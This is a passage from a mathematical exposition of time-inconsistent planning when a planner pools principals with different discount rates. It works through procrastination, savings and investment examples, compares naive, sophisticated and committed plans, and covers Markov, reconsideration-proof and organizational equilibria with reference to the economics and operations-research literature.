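| 6 | date 8 | 0.495 | 0.5 | act |

The pattern continues back to the start, so the planner would act at every even date and wait at every odd one. At date 0, it foresees that if it waits, it will wait again at date 1 and do the job only at date 2, so it does the job at once. With the same deadline, a naive planner would wait until date 10.

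If the last date were 11, all the choices would switch. The planner would act at odd dates, so it could wait at date 0, knowing it would do the job at date 1. A committed planner would choose the same plan, but the sophisticated planner follows it without a commitment device. Adding one date at the end therefore changes what the planner does today, even though it would finish the job long before that date. If there is no last date, the induction has no starting point, and both patterns of alternation are possible.

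The planner doesn't always alternate between acting and waiting. If the job paid 2 instead of 2.5, doing it at once would be worth 0.2. Doing it one to six periods later would be worth more, but doing it seven periods later would be worth only 0.191. Working backwards, the planner would act on the last date, wait on each of the six dates before it, act on the date before those, and so on. Depending on where the last date falls, it might do the job immediately or up to six periods late. Foresight therefore limits procrastination without necessarily preventing it, because a self acts when it sees that its successors would delay for too long.

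### Where foresight changes nothing

In the play-or-work problem, foresight doesn't help if later selves ignore the past. The state never changes, so the planner has the same options tomorrow whether it plays or works today. The future terms in the formula for an action's value are therefore the same for both actions, and only the present period affects the choice. Play is worth 0.5 in that period and work 0.3, so every self plays.

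The planner's expectations do not affect this choice. Even if it believed that its later selves would always work, playing now would be worth 0.5 + 2.7 and working now 0.3 + 2.7, so it would play. The only Markov equilibrium is therefore to play forever, which is worth 1.00, the same as the naive outcome.

The one-off task turns out differently because a self that does the job leaves its successors no decision to make. When the choice recurs, a self that works today gives up only its own turn to play. It could make later selves work only by changing their options or their responses, and Markov selves respond only to the state. Planners whose selves do respond to past behaviour can do better.

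A sophisticated planner that can't influence its successors gives every period to whichever principal has more at stake in the present one. Every self therefore plays unless the patient principal has more than 62.5% of the weight, which would make a period of work worth more than a period of play. A committed planner would divide the future between the principals, playing for a few periods at most and working from then on.

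### The savings problem

In the savings problem, each self can influence its successors through the stock it leaves them. Millner and Heal solve a general version in which any number of principals share a stock and the value of consumption is logarithmic. They look for a Markov equilibrium in which every self consumes a constant share of the stock.

Suppose that all later selves consume a share A of the remaining stock per year. The present self controls consumption for a brief interval of length ε. If the stock is S and the self consumes at rate c, it leaves S − cε. After another t years, the stock is down to (S − cε)e^(−At), and consumption at that moment has a value of

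ln A + ln(S − cε) − At

The present self's choice affects only the middle term, which is the same at every later date. With discount rates r₁ and r₂, one unit of value at every moment from now on is worth 1/r₁ to the first principal and 1/r₂ to the second. Leaving out everything that it can't affect, the self therefore chooses c to maximize

ε ln(c) + (w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂) ln(S − cε)

Setting the derivative to zero and letting ε shrink gives

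c = S / (w₁/r₁ + w₂/r₂)

The share A no longer appears, so the planner's best choice is the same share of the stock however much it expects its later selves to consume. If every self makes this choice, all their predictions are correct, so it is an equilibrium. When the weights add up to 1, the share is the weighted harmonic mean of the discount rates, which is the reciprocal of the weighted average of their reciprocals. For rates of 1% and 5% with equal weights, it is 1/(50 + 10), or one sixtieth of the stock a year. Interest on the stock would not change this share, because it would only add another term that the self's choice does not affect.

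The table compares the resulting path with the committed plan and with Strotz's faulty solution. The figures are consumption per year for an initial stock of 100.

| Years from the start | Committed plan | Sophisticated plan | Strotz's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 2.22 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

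The sophisticated and committed planners start by consuming at the same rate. The sophisticated planner then cuts consumption by a constant 1.67% a year, while the committed planner cuts it quickly at first and slowly later. The sophisticated planner therefore consumes more than the committed one for about a century and less after that. After 100 years it has 19% of the original stock left, compared with 31% under the committed plan. At each date the sophisticated planner foresees this and would like its later selves to save more, but consuming less now wouldn't change the share of the remaining stock that they consume.

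If the principals consume separately instead of together, a sophisticated planner also has to divide each year's consumption between them. Millner and Heal show that with logarithmic value, it always gives each principal a share equal to the principal's weight, which here is half. A committed planner would also start with equal shares, but after 50 years it would give the patient principal 88%. With either planner, total consumption is the same as when the principals consume together.

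An infinite horizon generally allows many other equilibria. Millner and Heal focus on this one because they treat the infinite problem as the limit of longer and longer finite problems, each of which has a single equilibrium, found by backward induction.

### Why the naive planner saves the same amount

The naive planner, which restarts the committed plan at every date, also consumes one sixtieth of the remaining stock each year. The two planners therefore act identically, but they make different forecasts. At the first date, the naive planner expects to have 52% of the stock left after 50 years, while the sophisticated planner correctly expects 43%.

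Pollak discovered this coincidence, which holds for every discount function as long as value is logarithmic. As the derivation above shows, later selves' choices affect the total value the planner gets from the stock, but not how much it gains by leaving a little more. If each later self consumes a larger share than the planner would like, the value of the future changes by the same amount whatever the size of the stock. The naive planner's wrong prediction about later selves therefore doesn't affect its choice.

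*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls such a plan "effectively consistent" and cites a 1981 proof by John Donaldson and Larry Selden that someone whose tastes never change could have chosen it. In the savings problem, that person would have a discount rate of 1.67%. Someone who saw only the consumption path could not tell whether this person, a naive pooled planner or a sophisticated one had chosen it.

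### When the two planners save differently

The naive and sophisticated planners save different amounts when value is not logarithmic. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who saves more, the naive or the sophisticated agent?*, study the family of functions c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where θ measures how reluctant the planner is to let consumption vary between dates. The logarithm corresponds to θ = 1. They prove that whenever the planner is inconsistent and has at least three periods to plan for, the sophisticated version saves more than the naive one if θ is above 1 and less if θ is below 1. The discount function can change the size of the difference but not which planner saves more.

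Groneck and colleagues argue that a sophisticated planner does not necessarily save more because it foresees that its later selves will be too impatient by its present standards. Those later selves are sophisticated too, and the planner is responding to how sophisticated selves will behave.

The result is easiest to see from the value of the stock the planner leaves behind. The sophisticated planner knows that its later selves will spend this stock less well, by its present standards, than the naive planner expects. In this family of problems every self consumes a fixed share of what it has, so the present value of leaving an amount S is K × S^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where K is positive and depends on how the later selves will spend S.

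If θ is below 1, the whole expression is positive, and worse spending lowers it, which means a smaller K. Each extra unit left behind is then worth less, so the planner consumes more now. If θ is above 1, the expression is negative, and worse spending makes it more negative, which means a larger K. Each extra unit left behind is then worth more, because it helps make up for the bad spending, so the planner consumes less now. With logarithmic value, the two effects cancel exactly.

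For the savings problem, the same method gives the naive planner a consumption share of 1 divided by the total of D(t)^(1/θ) over all time. The sophisticated planner's share is the value of A that solves A × [w₁/(r₁ + (1 − θ)A) + w₂/(r₂ + (1 − θ)A)] = 1.

| θ | Naive planner, share of stock per year | Sophisticated planner, share of stock per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.29% | 4.47% |
| 1 | 1.67% | 1.67% |
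| 2 | 0.67% | 0.65% |

The differences between the planners are small compared with the effect of θ itself. Groneck and colleagues find similarly small differences for θ = 2 in a model of lifetime saving with hyperbolic discounting. The sophisticated person consumes 0.8% less than the naive one at the start of life and 1.4% more at the end. With θ = 0.5, the differences are much larger. Economists have used values across this range. Macroeconomic studies often put θ at about 2, while some financial models match the data only with a value near 0.5. It is therefore uncertain even whether teaching people about their own inconsistency would make them save more, which was one practical reason for asking the question.

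The theorem also depends on each self consuming a fixed share of its wealth, however rich it is. Groneck and colleagues show that this remains true if the planner invests in risky assets, but not generally if it has an uncertain income or can't borrow. The wealth that a self passes on then affects the share that the next self consumes, as well as the amount. A sophisticated planner takes advantage of this, while a naive one doesn't notice it.

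In such cases even Pollak's coincidence can fail. In a three-period example with logarithmic value, uncertainty about income in the last period makes the two planners behave differently, but uncertainty about income in the middle period alone does not. When last-period income is uncertain, how much the middle self saves against that risk depends on the wealth it inherits.

### Diverse groups and the timing of investment

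A planner whose principals differ more in patience has a stronger tendency to change its mind. Ebert, Wei and Zhou (2020), in *Weighted discounting*, find that greater diversity in patience leads a sophisticated planner to invest later. Wei's doctoral thesis (2016), *Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications*, works through the same kind of model in detail.

The planner can pay a fixed cost I at any time to receive a project. The project's value x changes randomly, with an average growth rate b and volatility σ. Because future values of x are uncertain, the planner may do better by waiting. In the equilibrium that Wei finds, the planner invests as soon as x reaches a threshold x*.

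To find the threshold, we need to know how much the principals discount the wait. Suppose the project is currently worth x, which is below x*. A principal with discount rate r multiplies the eventual gain, x* − I, by an expected discount factor of (x/x*)^μ, where μ is the positive solution of

½σ²μ² + (b − ½σ²)μ − r = 0

A more impatient principal has a higher μ and so discounts the wait more heavily. The pooled value of waiting is the weighted average of these factors, multiplied by x* − I. In equilibrium, this value must meet the value of investing, x − I, without a kink at the threshold, so both must rise at the same rate there. That gives

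A(x* − I)/x* = 1, and therefore x* = I × A/(A − 1)

where A = w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ is now the average of the principals' values of μ. The condition on the slopes applies only to the pooled value. The threshold need not be the best one for either principal, and Wei compares the planner to a committee whose members are each time-consistent.

Suppose a project has a volatility of 20% a year and no average growth. If both principals had a discount rate of 3%, the planner would invest when the project was worth 2.22 times its cost. If their rates are 1% and 5%, with equal weights, the planner waits until the project is worth 2.31 times its cost. Alone, the patient principal would wait until it was worth 3.73 times its cost, and the impatient one until it was worth 1.86 times.

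Diversity delays the investment because μ rises more and more slowly as the discount rate increases. Spreading the rates around the same average therefore reduces A, which raises the threshold. More generally, Wei defines one group as more diverse than another if its discount rates are more dispersed in a sense that makes its pooled discount function at least as high as the other's at every delay. A group with the same average rate but a wider spread meets this condition.

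Making the group more diverse has two opposing effects on how long the planner waits. A more diverse group discounts distant gains less, which encourages waiting. But it is also more inconsistent, so it would follow through on fewer of its plans, and Wei notes that this usually leads to less waiting. In this model the first effect is always stronger, so the planner waits longer. Ebert and colleagues describe this delay as greater risk-taking, because the planner passes up a certain gain now in the hope of a larger one.

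## Is there only one foreseeing plan, and can the planner hold itself to a better one?

The one-off task has exactly one sophisticated plan when there is a last date, because the selves can reason backwards from it. If there is no last date, each self's best choice depends on what it believes its successors will do, and more than one set of beliefs can turn out to be correct. A planner that foresees its own behaviour perfectly may then have several plans open to it, some much better than others.

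### The one-off task without a last date

As before, a self waits if it expects the next one to act, and acts if it expects the next one to wait and the one after that to act. The selves can therefore act on even dates, which is worth 0.5 to the first self, or on odd dates, which is worth 0.525. If the job paid 2 instead of 2.5, there would be seven possible schedules, each with a self acting once every seven dates, worth between 0.2 and 0.306 to the first self.

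Millner and Heal choose one equilibrium in the savings problem by taking the limit of longer and longer finite problems. That method doesn't work here because each added date switches all the choices, so the finite plans never converge.

Both schedules also require the selves to act according to the date. When there is no last date, the date has no effect on what the planner can do or gain, so a Markov rule can depend only on whether the job is still undone. It must then give the same instruction to every self that finds the job undone. If that instruction is to act, a self that expects its successor to act would rather wait. If it is not to act, a self would rather act, because acting is worth 0.5 and never acting is worth nothing. No Markov equilibrium therefore exists unless the selves can randomise.

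Suppose that each self acts with probability p if the job is undone. Waiting then delays the job by at least one period and possibly by many, and a principal with discount factor δ multiplies its value by pδ/(1 − (1 − p)δ) on average. Doing the job is worth 1.25 to the patient principal and −0.25 to the impatient one. A self will randomise only if waiting is worth exactly as much as acting:

½ × 1.25 × 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p) − ½ × 0.25 × 0.3p/(0.7 + 0.3p) = 0.5

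The only solution is p = 7/12, or about 58%. On average, the planner does the job five sevenths of a period late.

| Plan | Patient principal | Impatient principal | Pooled value to the first self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on even dates | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Act on odd dates | 1.125 | −0.075 | 0.525 |
| Act with probability 7/12 at every date | 1.167 | −0.167 | 0.5 |

The randomised plan is fragile in one respect, because each self is indifferent between acting and waiting and so has no reason of its own to choose a probability of 7/12. The plan requires that probability only because any other would give the previous self a reason to act for certain or to wait for certain.

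### When an equilibrium exists

If later selves act with a probability below 7/12, the present self does best to act for certain, and if they act with a higher probability, it does best to wait for certain. The difficulty arises because its best probability of acting drops from 1 to 0 at 7/12, so it never equals the probability that later selves act.

Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, remove such jumps by adding a small bonus to the planner's objective. The bonus is λ times the entropy of the planner's choice, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. With the bonus, the best response shifts gradually from one action to the other as expectations change, so at some point it matches them. Cao and Wang prove that an equilibrium exists for every positive λ, and that some sequence of these equilibria converges to a randomised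 equilibrium of the original problem as λ shrinks to 0. Their proof covers problems with infinitely many states and unbounded rewards. To prove that the equilibrium is unique, even with the bonus, they also need to assume that the planner discounts the future heavily enough.

A finite horizon does not always guarantee a Markov equilibrium either, if the selves can't randomise. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, report that Peleg and Yaari constructed a simple finite problem without one. This can happen when a later self's behaviour changes abruptly at some level of the state. Suppose a self saves if it inherits more than 50 and spends heavily if it inherits 50 or less. Its predecessor might want to leave it just enough to make it save, but there is no smallest number above 50. At exactly 50, the later self may be indifferent between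 saving and spending. If it broke the tie according to how its predecessor had behaved, the predecessor could leave exactly 50. But that rule depends on the past, so it isn't Markov. Ekeland and Lazrak note that Goldman proved that history-dependent equilibria exist in finite problems, and Harris proved it for infinite ones.

### Many ways to save

Abrupt changes of behaviour can also create equilibria. In *Consumption-Savings Decisions with Quasi-Geometric Discounting*, Krusell and Smith (2002) study a present-biased planner that gives a benefit t periods away a weight of βδᵗ. A group of two principals has the same pooled discount function if one, with weight 1 − β, cares only about the present and the other, with weight β, has a discount factor of δ. In each period, the planner's current self divides the output from its capital between consumption and capital for the next self.

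Krusell and Smith construct saving rules that look like staircases. A self whose capital lies anywhere on one step leaves its successor exactly enough to stand at the start of the next step, and the steps get smaller and smaller as capital approaches some long-run level. To see why no self departs from such a rule, consider small changes in what it leaves behind:

- If it leaves a little more, the next self stays on the same step and consumes the extra. The present self doesn't find this worthwhile as long as an extra unit of capital yields less than 1/(βδ).
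- If it leaves a little less, the next self falls back a whole step and saves much less. By construction, a self at the start of a step is indifferent between moving up and staying where it is. Its predecessor is not. Comparing the next two periods from further away, the predecessor discounts the later one by δ and not by βδ, so it wants its successor to move up.

The threat of a large fall in saving thus disciplines each self, but only because neighbouring selves disagree. The steps can lie in many places. For any long-run level of capital at which an extra unit yields between 1 + (1 − δ)/(βδ) and 1/(βδ), there is a continuum of such rules, each with its own path. If δ is 0.95 and the principal who cares only about the present has 10% of the weight, capital can settle at any level where its return is between 5.8% and 17%. If both principals had a discount factor of 0.95, it would have to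 settle where the return is 5.3%. The theorem doesn't apply to the savings problem with rates of 1% and 5%, because the stock in that problem earns no interest.

Ekeland and Lazrak show that the multiplicity doesn't depend on the staircases, which are hardly realistic. In their model, a government adds up the lifetime values of living and unborn generations, so its discount function is a mixture of two exponentials, like D(t). They allow only saving rules that vary smoothly with the capital stock, and they still find a continuum of equilibria whose long-run capital can be anywhere within an interval. The interval shrinks to a point when the government discounts at the same rate as its citizens.

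Some assumptions restore uniqueness. According to Ekeland and Lazrak, Harris and Laibson proved that a model with uncertain income and limits on borrowing has a single smooth equilibrium if the discount function is close enough to an exponential. He and Zhou list several continuous-time models with a unique equilibrium, and in all of them the planner's actions do not affect the state's volatility. A planner with very diverse principals and a predictable environment meets neither condition.

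### Equilibria in continuous time

In continuous time, theorists disagree about how to define an equilibrium. Changing an action at a single instant has no effect, so they give each self control of a short interval of length ε, as in the derivation for the savings problem. A plan is a weak equilibrium if no deviation yields a gain that, divided by ε, stays positive in the limit as ε shrinks to 0. He and Zhou point out that a plan can pass this test even when a deviation would give the self a gain of ε². Possamaï and Rossato (2025), in *Variance strikes back*, add that a weak equilibrium may be only a stationary point of the self's payoff, where small changes have no first-order effect, and not an optimum. A strong equilibrium rules out every gain over short enough intervals, but several standard investment problems have none. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026) explain in *Here, there and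 everywhere* that several definitions remain in use, depending partly on how theorists measure deviations and how smooth they require a plan to be.

The Markov plan in the savings problem is weak but not strong. A self that controlled consumption for a short interval would start by consuming one sixtieth of the stock a year, as the plan requires, but would then reduce this share slightly, as the committed planner does. Over a one-year interval, this would gain it about 0.00003, whereas raising consumption by 1% at every date would gain it 0.6, so the distinction between weak and strong has almost no practical effect here.

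Whether there is only one foreseeing plan matters more in stopping problems. Deng, Yu and Zhang (2023), in *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates*, study a planner that decides when to stop on behalf of members with different discount rates. They start with any stopping rule, add every state where stopping at once would be better than waiting for the rule to take effect, and repeat this until nothing changes. Every resulting rule is an equilibrium in their sense, and there are usually many. Stopping immediately in every state is always one of them, because a self that expects its successors to stop at once can delay for only an instant. In the one-off task, by contrast, the periods have a fixed length, and a self that expects its successor to act gains by leaving the job to it.

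Wei's investment problem has a wide range of equilibria. In the example with discount rates of 1% and 5%, the planner invested once the project was worth 2.31 times its cost. By the test of Deng and colleagues, any threshold between 1 and 2.31 times the cost is also an equilibrium. If later selves will invest at 1.5 times the cost, a self whose project is worth less does best to wait, and one whose project is worth more gains nothing from an instant's delay. Thresholds above 2.31 fail the test because a self just below the threshold would invest early. Wei's condition that the values of waiting and investing meet without a kink rules out the lower thresholds, leaving only 2.31.

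All the selves would also agree on 2.31, since it gives the highest pooled value whatever the project is worth now. Deng and colleagues give conditions under which such a best equilibrium exists for a planner that simply adds up its members' values. Their paper also covers planners that care about how unequal those values are, by transforming each member's value before adding it, for example by counting no value above a fixed cap. With some caps and some mixtures of discount rates, there is no best equilibrium, and selves in different states would prefer different equilibria. Even with plain addition, there may be no equilibrium at all. In his thesis, Wei gives an example in which the equations for an equilibrium have no proper solution, and he attributes this to the group's diversity.

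### Threats in the play-or-work problem

In the play-or-work problem, Markov selves have no such choice and play forever, which is worth 1.00. To do better, later selves must respond to what earlier ones did. Suppose they follow this rule: play at the first date and work at every later date, but if any self has played when it should have worked, play forever.

A self that is due to work gets 3.00 from working, since its successors will also work. If it plays, it gets 0.5 now and its successors play forever, for a total of 1.00, so it chooses to work. If a self did lapse, each successor would expect all later selves to play regardless of what it did, so playing would be its best response. The rule is therefore an equilibrium after every possible past, and it gives the first self 3.20, the value of the committed plan.

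The threat is credible because the rule must be an equilibrium after every possible history. He and Zhou explain that theorists have not always imposed this requirement. Pollak's definition tests each self's choice whatever its predecessors did, whereas Peleg and Yaari's tests it only on the assumption that they kept to the plan. Under Peleg and Yaari's definition, a self could therefore be deterred by a threat that its successors would never carry out.

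But later selves also have a reason not to carry out the threat of playing forever. After a lapse, the next self is supposed to start playing forever, which is worth 1.00 to it. It could instead propose that everyone forget the lapse and restart the plan, which would be worth 3.20. Every later self would make the same proposal. If the self tempted to lapse expects this, the threat no longer deters it.

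A milder threat seems at first to solve the problem. If three selves play after each lapse and then work resumes, a self that lapses gets

0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.9⁴ × 3 = 2.91

which is still less than the 3.00 it gets from working. (Two periods of play would not be enough, since a lapse would then be worth 3.06.) The selves that carry out this punishment don't suffer from it. The first of them gets 3.06, the second 3.18 and the third 3.20, all more than a self that works. However, a self that is due to work would now like to pretend that someone had lapsed. It could do even better by declaring today the first date of a new plan, playing once and leaving the work to its successors. If every self may restart the plan in this way, all of them play, and the outcome is that of the naive planner.

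### Plans that no self wants to reconsider

Both threats fail because the rule is worth more after some pasts than after others. In *Reconsideration-proofness (1996)*, Narayana Kocherlakota proposed to exclude such rules. Nozawa (2015), in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*, restates the definition as three conditions on a rule:

1. It is an equilibrium after every possible past.
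2. It has the same value, to the self that is about to act, after every possible past.
3. No other rule that meets the first two conditions has a higher value.

The second condition follows from the idea that selves can switch. If the rule were worth less after one past than after another, a self in the worse position would act as if it were in the better one. The third condition lets the selves choose the best of the rules that no self would want to switch from in this way.

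The definition excludes self-fulfilling traps as well as threats. In one of Kocherlakota's examples, each self chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its payoff in each period is the square root of its own effort times the next self's. If every self expects the others to choose 0, none can gain by trying harder, so zero effort is an equilibrium. Full effort is also an equilibrium, and the definition selects it.

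In the one-off task, the definition excludes both alternating schedules. A self that is due to act gets 0.5, and would rather behave as if it were due to wait, which is worth 0.525. Acting with probability 7/12 gives every self 0.5, and no rule can give all of them more. If each self got more than 0.5, none would be willing to act, so the job would never be done and all would get nothing. Selves that can reconsider therefore cannot get the extra 0.025 from a well-chosen schedule.

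For the play-or-work problem, we need to let the planner divide its time. Let aₜ be the share of period t that it spends on play, so that the period gives 0.5aₜ to the impatient principal and 0.3(1 − aₜ) to the patient one. Now suppose that the planner plays for the whole of one period and then cuts the share by a third each time, so that aₜ = (2/3)ᵗ. To the self that begins this path, the play is worth

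0.5 × (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + …) = 0.75

and the time spent playing reduces the value of work from 3.00 by

0.3 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 0.75

The path is therefore worth exactly 3.00, the same as working forever. This also holds if the planner starts with any smaller share of play and reduces it by a third each period, because the gain and the loss shrink in the same proportion. Each later self on the path also gets 3.00, since it faces the same kind of path with a smaller initial share.

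This gives the selves a punishment that costs them nothing to carry out. They work forever unless someone lapses, and after a lapse they start the path at full play. A self that lapses by playing for a whole period gets 0.5 now. The path begins one period later, when play is worth half as much to the impatient principal and work is worth nine tenths as much to the patient one:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 2.25 = 2.90

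This is less than 3.00, so it works. The same calculation applies to a self that departs from the path during a punishment, which would restart the path. Every self gets 3.00, whatever happened before.

The punishment relies on the same disagreement that caused the problem. The self that begins the path considers 0.75 of extra play a fair exchange for 0.75 of lost work. To the self that lapsed one period earlier, the play is worth only 0.375 and the lost work 0.675, so the exchange is a loss of 0.3.

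No rule can give all the selves more than 3.00. Suppose that each of them got 3.00 + m, with m above 0. Write Pₜ for the value of present and future play at date t. A self's value is made up of the present period and the future values of play and work, and setting it equal to 3.00 + m at both this date and the next gives

2aₜ = 4Pₜ₊₁ + m

Future play is worth at least as much as the play in the next period alone, so Pₜ₊₁ is at least 0.5aₜ₊₁, and aₜ₊₁ is at most aₜ − m/2. The share of play would have to fall by at least m/2 every period until it became negative, which is impossible. Working forever is therefore reconsideration-proof, and the first self has to give up the extra 0.20 it would get from playing once.

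The result depends on time being divisible. If the planner must spend each whole period on either play or work, only two paths give every self the same value: working forever, worth 3.00, and playing forever, worth 1.00. The selves then can't punish a lapse from work without giving some of them a different value. A self that played once would still expect its successors to work, and would get 3.20 instead of 3.00. Only playing forever meets Kocherlakota's conditions, so the planner again gets the Markov outcome.

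Nozawa observes that reconsideration-proof rules are generally hard to find, and gives a procedure for a class of problems that includes four of Kocherlakota's five examples. For each possible value, the procedure repeatedly discards actions after which the selves could no longer keep to that value. It then searches for the highest value at which the remaining actions can make every deviation unprofitable.

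### Who goes first?

The second condition raises a difficulty when the state changes. In the savings problem, a self with half the stock can't get the same value as one with all of it, however well its successors behave. Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull (2018), in *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital*, report that an earlier attempt to extend the definition to such problems was so strict that many of them had no equilibrium. They instead separate the effect of the inherited state from that of the selves' actions, where the form of the problem allows it, and compare only the values of the actions. A path of actions then has to meet three conditions:

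- No restarting: no self would rather be at an earlier point on the path, so the value of the actions never falls from one self to the next.
- No delay: the first self can't do better by choosing what is best for it now and leaving its successor to begin the path.
- Optimality: no other path that meets these conditions is worth more to the first self.

The no-delay condition addresses a gap in the argument for working forever. Suppose the selves haven't started to cooperate. If the first self expects its successor to start working at the next date regardless, it will play today and get 3.20. Its successor will reason the same way, so no one will ever start. Working forever therefore fails the condition, although it is reconsideration-proof.

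A gradual path passes this test. Suppose the planner spends a share a of the first period on play and reduces that share by a third each period. This path is worth 3.00 to the first self. Playing for the whole first period and letting the next self begin the path is worth 3.20 − 0.3a, so the first self has no reason to delay as long as a is at least two thirds. If a is two thirds, the planner spends 67% of the first period on play, 44% of the second and 30% of the third. The impatient principal gets 0.50, the same as under the committed plan, and the patient principal gets 2.50 instead of 2.70.

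| Plan | What deters a lapse | Impatient principal | Patient principal | First self | Later selves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | Nothing | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Play once, then work | Playing forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Work forever | Full play, cut by a third each period | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Start with two thirds play and cut it by a third each period | Starting again at full play | 0.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

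Bassetto and colleagues find a similar gradual improvement in an economic growth model with the same kind of discounting as the staircase model. Suppose that one principal cares only about the present and has 30% of the weight, that the other has a discount factor of 0.96, and that 1% more capital produces 0.36% more output. By their formulas, the Markov planner saves 27.0% of output. The organizational equilibrium starts near that rate and rises towards 34.2%, just short of the 34.6% that a committed planner would save from its second period on. Bassetto and colleagues interpret the gradual rise as a way for institutions such as central banks to build goodwill slowly.

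In the savings problem, every self would be better off if they all consumed less. If all of them consumed the same share A of the stock per year, the value to each, apart from the effect of the stock it inherits, would be 60 ln A − 5,200A. This is highest when A is 60/5,200, or 1.15%, compared with the Markov share of 1.67%. Every self would value the move from the Markov share to this one as much as 8% more consumption at every date. No self can bring it about alone, because with logarithmic value its best response is still 1.67% whatever share the others consume.

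It is less clear how the selves would come to cooperate. Ekeland and Lazrak attribute the multiplicity of equilibria to successive governments' inability to coordinate their beliefs. They then single out the equilibrium that leads to the most capital in the long run as renegotiation-proof, assuming that all governments agree to use it. But that agreement requires the coordination that the governments were said to lack. Kocherlakota's definition also assumes that selves will jointly move to a better rule whenever one is available, without describing how they would find it or learn that the others had adopted it.

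The no-delay condition gives the first self a reason to begin, but it doesn't explain why that self should believe its successors will continue. If the first self expects them to play no matter what it does, its best choice is to play for the whole period, and in the Markov equilibrium they do play.

The next self is also indifferent between punishing a lapse and forgiving it, since it gets 3.00 if everyone carries out the punishment and 3.00 if everyone forgives the lapse and goes on working. The definition ensures only that the selves don't prefer to forgive. If the self tempted to lapse expects forgiveness with probability q, a lapse is worth 2.90 + 0.3q to it, so it will play and the plan will break down once q is above one third. The principals would not be indifferent, since punishment transfers 0.75 from the patient one to the impatient one.

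This is easier to imagine for a single planner than for a series of governments, because a single planner can write down one rule and record whether it has followed it, while a new government may not feel bound by its predecessor's understanding. The record has to be accurate, though. If a self worked as required but its successors wrongly concluded that it had played, they would start the punishment and that self would get 2.70 instead of 3.00. Even with a perfect record, foresight alone does not determine the outcome. Given two planners with the same principals and weights and equally correct predictions, one could play forever and the other work forever, depending on what each had come to expect of itself.

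## What does a committed plan look like, and what can hold it in place?

A committed planner's first self makes every decision, so the plan does not depend on what its selves expect of one another. In the play-or-work problem, the planner plays once and then works forever. To follow this plan, it has to know how far along it is, and something has to stop its later selves from going back to the original weights.

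### A clock or a memory

The play-or-work problem looks the same at every date, so a planner can't tell whether to play or work unless it knows the date or whether it has already played. Pitis concludes that when objectives have different discount factors, the planner's rewards must depend on the past, even if each objective's own rewards do not.

Remembering everything would be expensive, since after ten periods of play or work there are already 1,024 possible pasts. Pitis shows that the planner needs only one extra number for each principal. This number, yᵢ, starts at 1, and after every period the planner replaces it with

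yᵢ × δᵢ/γ

where γ is a discount factor for the planner itself. The planner then gives principal i a weight of wᵢyᵢ. These are the shrinking weights that time consistency requires, stored as part of the state. If γ is 1, the numbers after one period are 0.5 for the impatient principal and 0.9 for the patient one, so the planner works.

Pitis treats the value of γ as an ethical question and leaves it open. It could be the highest of the principals' discount factors, for example, or whatever makes the weights add up to 1. The choice doesn't affect what the planner does after a given past, because it scales all the weights equally. It matters only when comparing the planner's values after different pasts.

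With constant discount factors, yᵢ depends only on how many periods have passed, so the planner could just count periods instead. But Pitis also allows discount factors that vary with the state and the action. If a principal became more patient after each period of work, the planner could not get the right weights from the date alone. In either case, the planner has to keep its record, because if it loses the record, it starts again from the original weights and plays once more.

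### When the plan settles down

Operations researchers studied such plans long before Pitis, using Markov decision processes. In these models a planner observes a state and chooses an action, and the two together determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. Feinberg and Shwartz (1994), in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, showed that when a planner maximizes a sum of rewards with different discount factors, a fixed rule, which prescribes the same action whenever the same state recurs, may not come close to the best plan. In the play-or-work problem, the best fixed rule is to work forever, which is worth 3.00, compared with 3.20 for the best plan. Choosing at random between play and work would lower that value.

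They also proved that if there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal plan becomes a fixed rule after a certain date. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, extend the result to some infinite sums of discount functions and give a way to find such a date:

1. Find the actions that are best for the most patient principal alone.
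2. Find the smallest loss that a single departure from these actions can cause that principal.
3. For each other principal, take the difference between the best and the worst possible value, and multiply it by (δᵢ/δ)ᵗ, where δ is the most patient principal's discount factor. Once these amounts add up to less than the loss in step 2, the plan uses only the actions from step 1.

If step 1 leaves several actions, the next most patient principal chooses among them, and so on. The planner then works backwards from the date it has found to determine the earlier actions.

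In the play-or-work problem, the patient principal loses at least 0.3 from any departure from work, and the impatient one gains at most 1.00. The impatient principal's relative weight, (0.5/0.9)ᵗ, first falls below 0.3 at t = 3, so the planner must work from date 3 onwards. Working backwards shows that it should also work at dates 1 and 2. In the one-off task, the patient principal loses 0.125 from a period's delay, and the impatient one gains 0.25. The impatient principal's gain shrinks by two thirds each period relative to the patient one's loss, so the patient principal's choice prevails from date 1, when the committed planner does the job.

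The original weights affect only how long the plan takes to settle. If the impatient principal had ten times as much weight in the play-or-work problem, the planner would play for five periods instead of one before working forever.

Carmon and Shwartz point out that the result does not cover hyperbolic discounting. A group that discounts in this way, with factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, has no most patient member who could eventually take over. A principal who doesn't discount at all creates a different problem. Feinberg and Shwartz note in a later survey, *Mixed Criteria*, that a planner which adds a discounted reward to a long-run average may have no optimal plan. Suppose the principal who values work cared only about the average amount done in the long run. Playing for one more period before starting work would then do that principal no harm and would always benefit the other. Any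 plan that eventually switches to work could therefore be improved by switching one period later, but never switching would be even worse.

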